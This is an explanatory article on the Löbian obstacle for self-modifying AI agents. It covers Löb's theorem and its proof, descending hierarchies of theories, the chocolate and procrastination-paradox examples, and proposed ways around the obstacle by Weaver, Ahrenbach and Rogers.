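# Ways around the Löbian obstacle: bounded proofs, probabilistic self-trust and black-box cooperation compared

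## Why an agent cannot prove that its successor reasons soundly

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic and the theory of artificial agents. It arises for an agent that acts only when it has a proof that the action serves its goal. Such an agent has difficulty approving a successor (an agent that it builds, or that it becomes by changing its own code), even one with the same goal and the same rule of action. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Roughly, no consistent mathematical theory of moderate strength proves that everything it proves is true. The agent can therefore prove that its successor will act only on proofs, but not that what those proofs establish will be true.

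Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. Yudkowsky published the draft for comment with a post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They wanted agents of one design to be able to approve successors of the same design without limit, and called this property "tiling" because tiles of one shape can cover a floor in the same way. The obstacle comes from a short logical argument, and researchers have since tried to get past it by limiting which proofs an agent has to trust, proving what a successor will do instead of proving that it reasons well, judging the successor on its behaviour alone, or replacing proof with probability.

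### Theories, proofs and the box

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof in the theory is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules. A simple program can check a proof. The theory that matters most here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. These axioms specify how addition and multiplication work, and they include induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it.

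PA's statements are all about numbers, but numbers can encode text, as they do in computer files. In 1931 Kurt Gödel used this fact to express "this list of statements is a proof of φ" as a claim of arithmetic. "There is a proof of φ" can then be expressed in arithmetic too, and logicians write it as □φ. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves φ. It is a statement about T made from outside T, whereas □φ is a sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not prove.

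Anyone who believes PA's axioms will also believe that whatever PA proves is true. For a single sentence φ, that belief is □φ → φ, "if φ is provable in PA, then φ". The soundness schema is the collection of these statements, one for each sentence φ. How much of the schema does PA itself prove?

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves some statements of the form "if P is provable in PA, then P". For example, PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves every conditional that ends in "then 2 + 2 = 4", including "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable in PA, then 2 + 2 = 4". Löb's theorem shows that PA proves a statement of this form only when it also proves P.

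### Löb's theorem and its proof

Let T be PA, or any theory that extends PA with axioms that a program could list. Löb's theorem states that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Löb was answering a question from another logician, Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. Apparently, H could be either true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that H is provable by Löb's theorem, because T proves H ↔ □H and therefore □H → H, from which the theorem gives that T proves H.

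The proof uses three facts about provability, called the derivability conditions. Löb obtained them by simplifying a set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939.

1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Once a proof exists, T can verify it by calculation.
2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ combine into a proof of ψ.
3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition again, now as something that T itself proves.

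The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, Gödel's diagonal construction gives a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). Roughly, L means "if L is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T proves every line of the following argument.

1. L → (□L → φ), from the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by the second condition.
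4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by the second condition again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
8. L, because line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
9. □L, from line 8 by the first condition.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for every φ. The proof does not use the supposition until line 7, and φ follows from there in three steps. The argument has the same pattern as Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ" seems to establish any φ. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the paradox into a theorem.

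Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* derives it in one line by taking φ to be the contradiction 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), "T does not prove a contradiction". If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T does not prove its own consistency. According to the same article, Löb's theorem covers every predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions, not only the standard one, so encoding "provable" differently does not avoid the result if the new predicate still satisfies those conditions.

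The theorem still allows an agent that has a proof of φ to assert φ and act on it. However, it prevents the agent from inferring φ merely from knowing that a proof of φ exists or will exist. This limit makes little difference to an agent working alone, but it matters when the agent must rely on proofs that another agent has not yet found.

### A parent and a child

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has a parent, a child and a goal G. Call an action *safe* if performing it leads either to G or to no change that matters. The parent's motors move only after a checking program has received a valid proof, in a theory T, that the proposed action is safe. The child, if the parent builds it, will work in the same way, with the same T and the same G. Building the child is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof in T that building it is safe. The obvious argument goes like this:

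1. The parent reads the child's code and proves that the child performs an action *a* only if □(*a* is safe).
2. The parent passes from □(*a* is safe) to "*a* is safe", for every action *a* open to the child.
3. Whatever the child does is therefore safe, and if the child does nothing, nothing changes. So building it is safe.

The first step is ordinary program analysis, in which the parent confirms that every command to the child's motors passes through the checker. The third step is trivial. The second step is the soundness schema, applied to sentences of the form "*a* is safe", and Löb's theorem blocks it. By that theorem, if T proved "if it is provable that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe", T would already prove that *a* is safe. A parent that could take this step for every action would therefore have a proof that every action is safe, including any that wrecks G, so its theory could not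 help it choose between actions.

If T is sound, the child will only do safe things, and outside observers can see this. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein pointed out an oddity here in MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). The designers trust proofs in the agent's theory, or they would have given it a different theory, yet the agent cannot share that trust.

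The parent could avoid the second step by working out each thing the child will do and proving for itself that each is safe. Löb's theorem allows this, because the parent then holds the proofs. But the parent would have done all of the child's thinking in advance, and would have little reason to build it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff instead ask that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions, a requirement they call the Vingean principle.

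### Successors that grow weaker

The parent can take the second step if its theory is stronger than the child's. Let PA+1 be PA together with the soundness schema for PA, let PA+2 be PA+1 together with the soundness schema for PA+1, and so on. Because the parent reasons about all of the child's possible actions at once, it needs a slightly more general form of the schema, with a variable: for every number *x*, if PA proves φ(*x*), then φ(*x*).

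A parent that reasons in PA+1 can approve a child that reasons in PA, because the missing inference is one of the parent's axioms. But that child has only PA, so it cannot approve a child of its own that uses PA. A parent with PA+10 can approve a child with PA+9, which can approve a grandchild with PA+8, and so on for ten generations, until the sequence ends at PA. None of these agents can approve a child with a stronger theory than its own either, because a theory that proved a stronger theory sound would also prove itself sound, since the stronger theory contains all of its theorems.

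Starting the first agent at an infinite level does not prevent the sequence of theories from running out. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with infinite ordinals, the first of which, ω, comes after every finite number. PA+ω is the theory that contains PA+*n* for every finite *n*. An agent that uses it can approve a child with PA+*n* for any finite *n*, however large, since it has the soundness schema for each of these theories. It cannot approve a child with PA+ω, because PA+ω cannot prove its own soundness schema. Its first child must therefore use PA+*n* for some particular finite *n*, and the countdown begins there. Starting at ω + ω only delays this. The first child takes some level ω + *n*, its descendants step down to ω in at most *n* generations, and the agent at ω must then choose a finite level for its child. The countdown always ends because the ordinals are well-ordered,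 which means that every strictly descending sequence of them stops after finitely many steps.

When a generation drops a level, it loses at least the proof that its own theory is consistent, which its parent could give and it cannot. Goodstein sequences show that the loss extends beyond statements about consistency to ordinary arithmetic.

Such a sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2, so that 4 becomes 2². Each step replaces the base with the next integer wherever it appears, subtracts 1, and writes the result in the new base, exponents included. Starting from 4, the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 in base 3. The second step gives 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41, and the third gives 60. The sequence that starts from 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts from 4 grows for a very long time but also reaches 0, after a number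 of steps that has more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence of this kind reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove this.

For each single starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but it does not prove the general statement about all starting numbers. PA+1 does, because it has the soundness schema. PA proves that for every *k* there is a PA-proof that the sequence from *k* reaches 0, and PA+1 can therefore prove that for every *k* the sequence does reach 0. (Adding only the statement that PA is consistent would not be enough.) Suppose a machine waits for a number from outside, runs the Goodstein sequence from it, and delivers G when the sequence reaches 0. An agent with PA+1 can prove in advance that switching the machine on will bring about G whatever number arrives, but its child, with PA,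 cannot prove this.

Nobody expects an agent to meet a machine like that, and a first agent with PA+*n*, for some enormous *n*, may lose nothing of practical use for a very long time. The design still does not tile, because every agent in the line would have a different theory and the length of the line would depend on the *n* chosen at the outset.

### The chocolate problem

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2017) reduces the situation to a simpler puzzle, which is the running example from here on. Somebody either offers a program X chocolate or shows it the source code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to the chocolate and so does every program it accepts as a successor, every program those programs accept, and so on forever. Otherwise X is a *loser*. To avoid the difficulty of searching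 for proofs, Slepnev gives X an oracle for PA, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves a given statement.

Chocolate plays the part of the goal G, and winning is the property that ought to pass down the line. It is easy to write a program that wins. The hard part is to write one that also accepts a decent range of successors. Slepnev lists three simple winners, each of which always answers yes to chocolate:

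1. The first refuses every successor. It wins, but it is too restrictive, since it can never change or improve.
2. The second accepts Y if and only if Y's source code is identical to its own. This one does have successors, but only exact copies. Rename a variable, or speed up a subroutine without changing a single answer, and the program refuses the result. Slepnev's complaint is that it is too sensitive to details of implementation.
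3. The third accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y is a winner. This is the chocolate version of the agent that acts only on proofs, and it is much more liberal. But it refuses itself.

The third program's refusal is a simple case of the Löbian obstacle. Call the program P. Given that PA is sound, P is a winner, since everything it accepts is a winner. Suppose PA proved this. By the definition of winning, PA would then also prove that every program P accepts is a winner, which means that whenever PA proves "Y is a winner", Y is one. Now let Y be a program that always refuses chocolate. PA proves that Y is a loser, so "Y is a winner" is equivalent in PA to 0 = 1. PA would therefore prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove that P is a winner, and P refuses its own copy. *Working through a small tiling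 result* (Payor, 2025) uses the same chocolate-refusing program to make this point.

P does accept the first two programs, because PA can prove that they win. A line that starts with P can therefore continue, but only with a successor that accepts exact copies of itself and nothing else, or that accepts no program at all. If P had an oracle for PA+1, it would accept the version of itself with an oracle for PA, which repeats the descending hierarchy. Slepnev and Payor each offer a program that does better by changing the statement it tries to prove.

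### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

People have disputed the importance of this mathematics, though not its correctness, since the 2013 draft appeared. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the difficulty will block AI, or that a working system would resemble their model. In his announcement, Yudkowsky describes the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defends the exercise by comparing it to chess. A recipe for perfect play with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, but he argues that a person who could not give even that recipe would be confused about the game and unprepared to build a real player. He concedes that nobody can be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying agents.

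One commenter on the announcement questioned that concession. A system that improves itself can be modeled in many ways, for example as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and the commenter saw no reason to think that a logic-based agent was more likely than the others to resemble a real self-improving system. Yudkowsky replied that any crisp formalism gives people something to find fault with, and that a list of the properties it lacks would itself be progress. His reply justifies starting with some formalism, but does not address whether a logic-based one is more likely to be realistic.

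Another objection is that people foresee their own future conduct tolerably well, and change their habits and beliefs all the time, without proving anything or running into Löb's theorem. In the interview with MIRI, Fallenstein answers that the changes people make to themselves are tiny. They don't alter the design of the brain, and even the step from chimpanzee to human was small compared with what a program with access to all of its own code could do. Her interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, adds that people's goals do drift. Both points seem right, but they show only that human experience is weak evidence about long chains of deep changes, not that informal reasoning would fail on such a chain. Fallenstein thinks it fairly likely that it would fail, and says that a person who did succeed would probably do so by writing proofs and having a computer check them.

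Program verification seems at first to be stronger counter-evidence, but it works only while the parent can follow the child's design in detail. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding how programs behave, yet engineers prove facts about real software every day by writing programs that are easy to analyse. A loop whose counter falls at each pass must end, for example, and engineers can check every state of a finite system. An agent could likewise build only successors that it can analyse, but it would still be unable to prove that a copy of itself is safe. That difficulty does not come from Rice's theorem, and the parent could tolerate being unable to prove some other safe successors safe. When the child is to design a grandchild by methods that the parent does not understand, the parent has to rely on the general argument that the child will build only what it has proved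 safe, and that argument needs the soundness schema.

MIRI's argument for requiring proof starts from the number of times an AI might rewrite itself. For an AI to keep its goals with 99 per cent probability through a billion rewrites, a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough. Tests on samples do not give that much confidence, especially about how a system will behave once it has become far more capable than anything its builders can simulate. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, and its risk of error does not accumulate with each step. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested using a statistical tool instead, the martingale, which links the possible failures at different steps so that their total probability stays bounded over very long runs. Fallenstein grants that this would allow somewhat larger risks at some steps, but most steps would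 still require extreme confidence, and she knows of no source for it except formal proof. The argument therefore depends on there being very many rewrites, each able to do irreparable damage. It is much weaker if there are few rewrites, or if somebody can notice and undo the damage.

Any practical AI will also be uncertain about most things. Fallenstein expects it to use logic mainly to reason about its own code, as it would run on ideal hardware, and probability for the rest. She doubts that probability removes the problem. Löb's theorem, like Alan Turing's result on the halting problem and Alfred Tarski's on truth, depends on self-reference, and similar arguments defeat the simplest ways of letting a probabilistic reasoner describe itself. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a later paper, likewise argues that the obstacle matters beyond one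 formalism. It also describes an opposite failure, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that trusts its successors too readily puts off an important task forever.

Some existing programs rewrite themselves without first proving that the changes are sound. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own code to do better on programming tasks and keeps an archive of the resulting agents. Its changes included better editing tools and a record of earlier attempts and why they failed. Löb's theorem does not block such a system, because the system never tries to prove that its successor reasons soundly. Its designers get evidence only about performance on the tasks they chose, so an agent in the archive can score well on those tasks and still fail on others.

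## What a solution must deliver, and the danger of trusting too easily

An agent can easily get past the Löbian obstacle by giving up part of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked for. The chocolate-problem program that accepts only exact copies of itself plainly does this, but more sophisticated proposals fail in less obvious ways. Six tests make the proposals easier to compare.

### Six tests

1. *Self-acceptance.* The agent approves an exact copy of itself, the copy approves another copy, and so on without limit. The program that accepts only copies passes, and the one that accepts whatever PA proves to be a winner fails.
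2. *Undiminished strength.* Every agent in the line can prove at least as much as the one before it. The descending hierarchy of theories fails, although every approval in it is correct.
3. *The Vingean principle.* The agent approves a successor without working out its particular actions. A program fails if it accepts Y only after calculating Y's answer to each question that Y will ever face.
4. *Generality.* The agent also approves good successors whose code differs from its own or works better. The program that accepts only copies fails.
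5. *No false trust.* Whatever the agent approves does in fact serve the goal. A program that accepts every successor passes the tests of self-acceptance and generality but fails here, because it accepts the program that always refuses chocolate.
6. *Expressiveness.* The agent can state and act on a wide range of goals, and of claims about its own reasoning. If its language had no way to express "there is a proof of φ", Löb's theorem would not trouble it, but it could not describe a successor that acts on proofs either.

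Self-acceptance matters even to an agent that has no plans to change. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* treats leaving the code alone as a choice of successor too, because an identical agent will be in the agent's place at the next step. The same paper applies this to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than not rewriting. The machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot rule out that, if it stays as it is, its future self will reason in an inconsistent theory. Since everything can be proved in an inconsistent theory, that future self might happen to "prove" that the best possible policy is worth adopting, and adopt it. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than doing nothing.

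The Vingean principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates it with Deep Blue, whose programmers decided to run it against Garry Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They had good reason to believe it would play to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the stronger a chess program seems, the surer people become of the final result and the less sure of its next move. In formal work, the principle becomes a rule about quantifiers: a successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside phrases such as "for every action". "For every action *a*, if the child does *a*, then the child has proved that *a* is safe" obeys the rule, while "The child will open the valve at noon, and opening the valve is safe" breaks it by naming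 a particular action. The rule matters most when the successor is the better reasoner. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, want an agent to reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent.

Several of the tests conflict. For example, generality makes the ban on false trust harder to meet, because an agent that accepts more kinds of successor has to be right about more kinds. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski asks which properties of an agent persist over time, aiming to ensure that an AI system will not be motivated to remove its own safeguards. Very different programs could share such a property, but an agent deciding whether to trust them would still have to establish that each one has it.

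The Vingean principle also makes false trust harder to avoid, because an agent that obeys it needs a general reason to believe that unforeseen actions will be good. The soundness schema is the obvious candidate, but the descending hierarchy supplies it only by giving up undiminished strength. Giving the agent an axiom that its own theory is sound may seem an easy way to keep that strength.

### The procrastination paradox

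Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each moment, the agent can either press the button or do nothing and hand over to an exact copy of itself, which will face the same choice at the next moment. If the agent finds a proof in its theory T that handing over will still lead to a press, it hands over. Otherwise, it presses the button.

We number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let φ(*n*) be the statement "if agent *n* hands over, some later agent presses". We then give T an axiom of self-trust: for every *n*, if T proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*). Agent *n* can reason in T as follows.

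1. Suppose that I hand over. Agent *n* + 1 will then either press or hand over.
2. If it presses, a later agent has pressed, as required.
3. If it hands over, it has found a proof of φ(*n* + 1), because its code does not let it hand over otherwise. So □φ(*n* + 1).
4. By the axiom of self-trust, φ(*n* + 1) is true. Agent *n* + 1 hands over, so some agent after it presses.
5. In both cases a later agent presses. This proves φ(*n*).

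Agent *n* now has the proof it was looking for, so it hands over. Every other agent finds the same proof and also hands over, so nobody ever presses the button. T is inconsistent, because it proves that somebody presses the button and also that every agent finds the proof and hands over, which means that nobody does.

The fault lies in the fourth step. The other steps use only the agents' code and ordinary logic, but the fourth goes from "T proves it" to "it is true", where T is the theory in which the agents themselves reason. An agent that uses PA, or ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), cannot take this step. It finds no proof that handing over is safe, so it presses. *Problems of Self-reference* therefore describes the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warns that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Yudkowsky used a version of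 the argument in 2013 against one attempt to avoid the obstacle, and Fallenstein used another in 2014 against a system that replaces proofs with probabilities.

The line of agents passes the first three tests. Each agent approves an exact copy of itself, without limit, and none is weaker than the one before it or predicts what its successor will do. They still fail at their only goal, so false trust needs its own test. The agents would never discover the mistake by experience, because even after a million moments without a press, their observations are compatible with their belief that a later agent will press.

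One commenter on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the problem to a missing base case rather than to trust. The agents have an argument that passes the guarantee from each agent to the one before it, but there is no agent at which the guarantee starts. The commenter notes that the button does get pressed if the relation between agents and successors is well-founded, meaning that no line of successors can go on forever. If everybody knows that there will be only a hundred agents, for example, the last one must press because it has no successor, and the others can rely on it. This diagnosis seems correct, but self-acceptance requires approval without limit, and a well-founded line must end, just as the descending hierarchy of theories does.

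Changing the goal is another way out. If the button must be pressed by a deadline, some agent can no longer put it off. The agents could also keep unlimited trust but apply it only to goals whose failure would show up at some definite time, such as "For every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by *t*." Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can trust the next about such statements. This restriction excludes "Somebody presses the button at some time," because there is no definite time at which that goal has failed. Agents restricted in this way are safe from the paradox but less expressive.

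### Weaver's assertible statements

The paradox depends on a parent inferring truth from provability. A parent might be able to use a weaker conclusion about what its child has proved, if that conclusion is still strong enough to act on. Weaver (2013) develops this idea in detail in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, starting with a case in which no agent delegates its power to act.

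A machine M may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M then knows □A (that A is provable) but cannot infer A, so it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Changing M's rules so that □A licenses whatever A licenses solves this case. The change is not enough for a machine that has proved "for every *n*, □A(*n*)" and needs "for every *n*, A(*n*)", or for one that has proved only "A or □A". Nor can M delete the boxes from the statements it proves. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Deleting the boxes turns this true statement into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

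Weaver instead adds a new predicate to the language. Write Wφ for "φ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ. His rules for W include these:

- φ → Wφ, which he calls capture.
- W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ).
- "φ and ψ" is assertible exactly when φ and ψ both are.
- "For every *n*, φ(*n*)" is assertible exactly when φ(*n*) is assertible for every *n*.

He leaves out the converse of capture, Wφ → φ, which he calls release. Release would amount to assuming that every justification is sound, including any that relied on release itself. He also uses intuitionistic logic, in which "φ or not φ" is not automatically a theorem, and he does not assume "φ or not φ" for statements that contain W.

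A sentence L that means "L is not assertible" shows why release must be given up. If L is true, then L is not assertible, because that is what L means, but capture implies that L is assertible. So L is false. If release held, the assertibility of L would imply L, and since L is false, L could not be assertible. But that is what L means, so L would also be true, a contradiction. Without release, the reasoning stops at "L is false", with no contradiction.

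Weaver's last axiom is that all of the other axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves □φ → Wφ for every sentence φ, where □ refers to proofs in that same system. The proof goes through the lines of an arbitrary derivation and shows that each line is assertible if the earlier ones are. Löb's theorem does not apply, even though the result resembles a theory proving its own soundness schema, because the conclusion is the weaker Wφ and not φ. Weaver also shows from outside the system that if the arithmetic theory he started from is sound, the extended system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on for any finite number of Ws.

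To use this, Weaver adds a rule that Wφ licenses whatever φ licenses. M can now act on its assistant's report, since □A gives WA. It can also go from "for every *n*, □A(*n*)" to "for every *n*, WA(*n*)", and then to W(for every *n*, A(*n*)). It gets WA from "A or □A" by capture. Weaver's system seems to do everything an agent needs if the agent delegates only the search for proofs.

A successor that acts on its own judgement is harder, as Weaver acknowledges. One of his suggestions is to forbid the second agent to act at all, which turns it back into an assistant. The other is a chain of agents M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, with a weakened standard for action. Let Γ be "the goal is achieved", and call Γ *k*-fold assertible if it is true with *k* copies of W in front of it. Agent M₁ may act if it proves that its action makes Γ κ₁-fold assertible, M₂ if it proves that its action makes Γ κ₂-fold assertible,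 and so on. The κs are constants about which the system says only that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on forever. M₁ can then approve M₂:

1. By reading M₂'s code, M₁ proves that M₂ performs an action only if there is a proof that the action makes Γ κ₂-fold assertible. M₁ also needs a proof that M₂ will do something.
2. Whatever is provable is assertible. So it is assertible that M₂'s action, whichever it is, makes Γ κ₂-fold assertible.
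3. By capture, it is assertible that M₂ performs the action.
4. So it is assertible that Γ is κ₂-fold assertible. In other words, Γ is κ₁-fold assertible, which is what M₁ had to prove.

M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way. All the agents use the same formal system, so their strength does not decline, and M₂'s actions appear only inside quantifiers. But M₁ concludes only that the goal is κ₁-fold assertible, and without release it cannot remove the Ws to conclude that M₂ will achieve the goal.

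An outside observer who accepts Weaver's reliability theorem could remove the Ws on M₁'s behalf only if κ₁ were an ordinary number, because the theorem covers only finite numbers of Ws. But the equations make κ₁ equal to κ₂ + 1, κ₃ + 2, κ₄ + 3 and so on, so it would have to be larger than every ordinary number. The system is still consistent, because any one proof uses only finitely many of the equations.

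Weaver does not discuss the button, but his derivation seems to go through for it. Each agent always either presses or hands over, so every agent has a license to hand over to the next. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. If κ₁ were really 1,000, then M₁₀₀₁ would have no Ws left and would have to prove Γ itself, which it could do by pressing. The agents can keep approving successors forever only because the countdown never reaches zero, and for the same reason no agent ever has to press. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard, and he doubts that the problem of delegated action, as currently posed, has a standard one.

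### Beliefs that only have to be consistent

Philosophers and game theorists often describe rational agents with logics that have an operator B for belief and an operator K for knowledge. Löb's theorem can be derived for these operators too. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), the derivation requires that the agent can form self-referential sentences, believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes every theorem of the logic, and believes that it believes whatever it believes. The last condition, Bφ → BBφ, is called positive introspection.

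Such a logic becomes inconsistent if it also requires beliefs to be consistent. The agent believes every theorem, so it believes that its beliefs are consistent. It must then also believe 0 = 1, by the argument that derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from Löb's theorem, and this contradicts the consistency requirement. Ahrenbach shows that several of the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way once they allow self-reference.

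Ahrenbach responds by dropping positive introspection. In his first replacement logic, knowledge is true and implies belief, beliefs never contradict one another, and an agent believes φ only if it considers it possible that it knows φ. A second logic weakens the last requirement a little. He argues that this suits a cautious agent better than assuming all its beliefs amount to knowledge.

These logics have no parent and child, but they can be applied to them. Suppose the parent has established that the child believes "this action achieves the goal". The parent may infer that the child does not also believe the opposite, and that the child considers it possible that it knows the action will work. Both can be true of a child whose belief is coherent but false, so the parent still has no reason to think that the action achieves the goal. It would be enough to establish that the child knows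 the action will work, since what is known is true. However, the parent can learn from the child's code only which proofs the child will act on, and it must assume that those proofs are sound to treat their conclusions as knowledge.

Dropping positive introspection does not make the knowledge operator safe either. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know D. This conclusion is equivalent to D, so the logic has proved D. Since the agent knows every theorem, it knows D, which is a contradiction. The argument is a form of the knower paradox, which the philosopher Schwarz places in a wider family that Richard Montague discussed in 1963. It does not use positive introspection, but it does use two principles that Ahrenbach keeps, that whatever the agent knows is true and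 that the agent knows every theorem. His safety proof shows only that one ingredient of Löb's theorem is missing. Since he insists that humanlike agents can form sentences like D, his logics are inconsistent for the agents he has in mind.

The belief operator on its own avoids this argument because a belief need not be true, but for the same reason it is useless to the parent. Dropping the assumption that beliefs are true does not remove every danger, since Schwarz describes a related paradox that does not use that assumption.

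### Trust that stays outside the proofs

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post by Morgan Rogers, argues that there was never an obstacle. Formal symbols mean nothing until something connects them to the world, and no formal system can guarantee that its own connection is a good one. An agent that acts on its proofs must therefore already believe, outside the system, that they are accurate about its surroundings. Rogers compares this to Hume's problem of induction: people cannot prove that their reasoning will keep working, but they rely on it anyway. The agent should extend the same belief to other agents' proofs, since a proof in its own logic is equally good whoever finds it, and so it can let a more powerful subordinate do the proving.

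Abram Demski replied in the comments that the original proofs still apply, and he asked repeatedly what the new agent would do differently. If the agent reasons in a logic L and uses its extra belief, "L is sound", as an axiom, then it is reasoning in a stronger logic, L plus that axiom. This puts it back in the descending hierarchy, unable to approve a child that holds the same extra belief. If the belief plays no part in its decisions, the agent is the same as before and still refuses its own copy.

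Rogers accepted the mathematics but rejected the definition of trust. He argued that an agent obviously trusts its own reasoning when it acts, so a definition under which it doesn't must be wrong. He proposed that both agents hold the stronger beliefs but accept only proofs in L. He said that whether the child will then act well on its proofs is a separate problem. Demski replied that, to him, a solution must let the agent actually decide to delegate. Much later he conceded that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had said only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present an obstacle.

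That concession seems fair about the word "trust", but it does not supply the missing agent. As Rogers says, an agent can act on its proofs without first proving that they are reliable, and the original parent does this whenever it acts for itself. But before it builds a child, it must prove under its own rule that the child's actions will be safe, and a belief it doesn't use in its proofs can't help it do that.

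Rogers could change the rule so that the parent acts directly on its belief in soundness. If the parent does this only for particular conclusions that others report to it, the result resembles Weaver's machine with an assistant. It is safer still if each report includes the proof. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes something similar for self-modifying software, where each modification must carry a proof, which makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the parent from checking a proof it has already received. But if the new rule lets the parent approve any child that acts only on proofs in L, and the child follows the same rule, the agents in front of the button can again justify handing over to a successor forever.

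## Bounding the trust: levels of theories and lengths of proofs

An agent that reasons in PA cannot trust its successors' proofs at all, while the agents in front of the button trust theirs too much. Several proposals are meant to allow a degree of trust between these extremes. Some limit the number of levels of theory through which trust can pass, which can support an endless line of agents, provided that no agent can prove how many levels remain. Others limit the length of the proofs that an agent relies on. Each agent can then prove what it needs to know about its successor, but doing so takes more work as the limit grows.

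### Stacks of trust with no bottom

An agent's designers trust its theory, so they would be content for it to act when it has proved that an action is safe, or proved that it could prove this, and so on. Suppose the agent may perform an action *a* if, for some number *k*, the statement "*a* is safe" holds with *k* boxes in front of it. A parent that reads the child's code then learns that whenever the child acts, PA proves that such a *k* exists. To approve the child, the parent needs such a *k* to exist. Inferring this from the fact that PA proves it uses the soundness schema again, so the parent is no better off.

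A circular definition does worse. Gödel's diagonal construction allows us to define an action as *acceptable* if it is safe or if PA proves that it is acceptable. For every action *a*, this definition implies "if PA proves that *a* is acceptable, then *a* is acceptable". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that every action is acceptable, including those that wreck the goal.

Another idea is to turn the hierarchy PA+*n* upside down. Let T₀ be PA with the soundness schema for T₁, let T₁ be PA with the schema for T₂, and so on. No theory has its own soundness schema as an axiom, and there is no lowest level at which the line has to stop. However, the theories are identical except for their indices, so raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this. For any φ that does not mention the indices, T₀ therefore proves that if T₀ proves φ, so does T₁. By the soundness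 schema for T₁, it also proves that if T₁ proves φ, then φ. T₀ thus proves its own soundness for all such sentences, so it is inconsistent.

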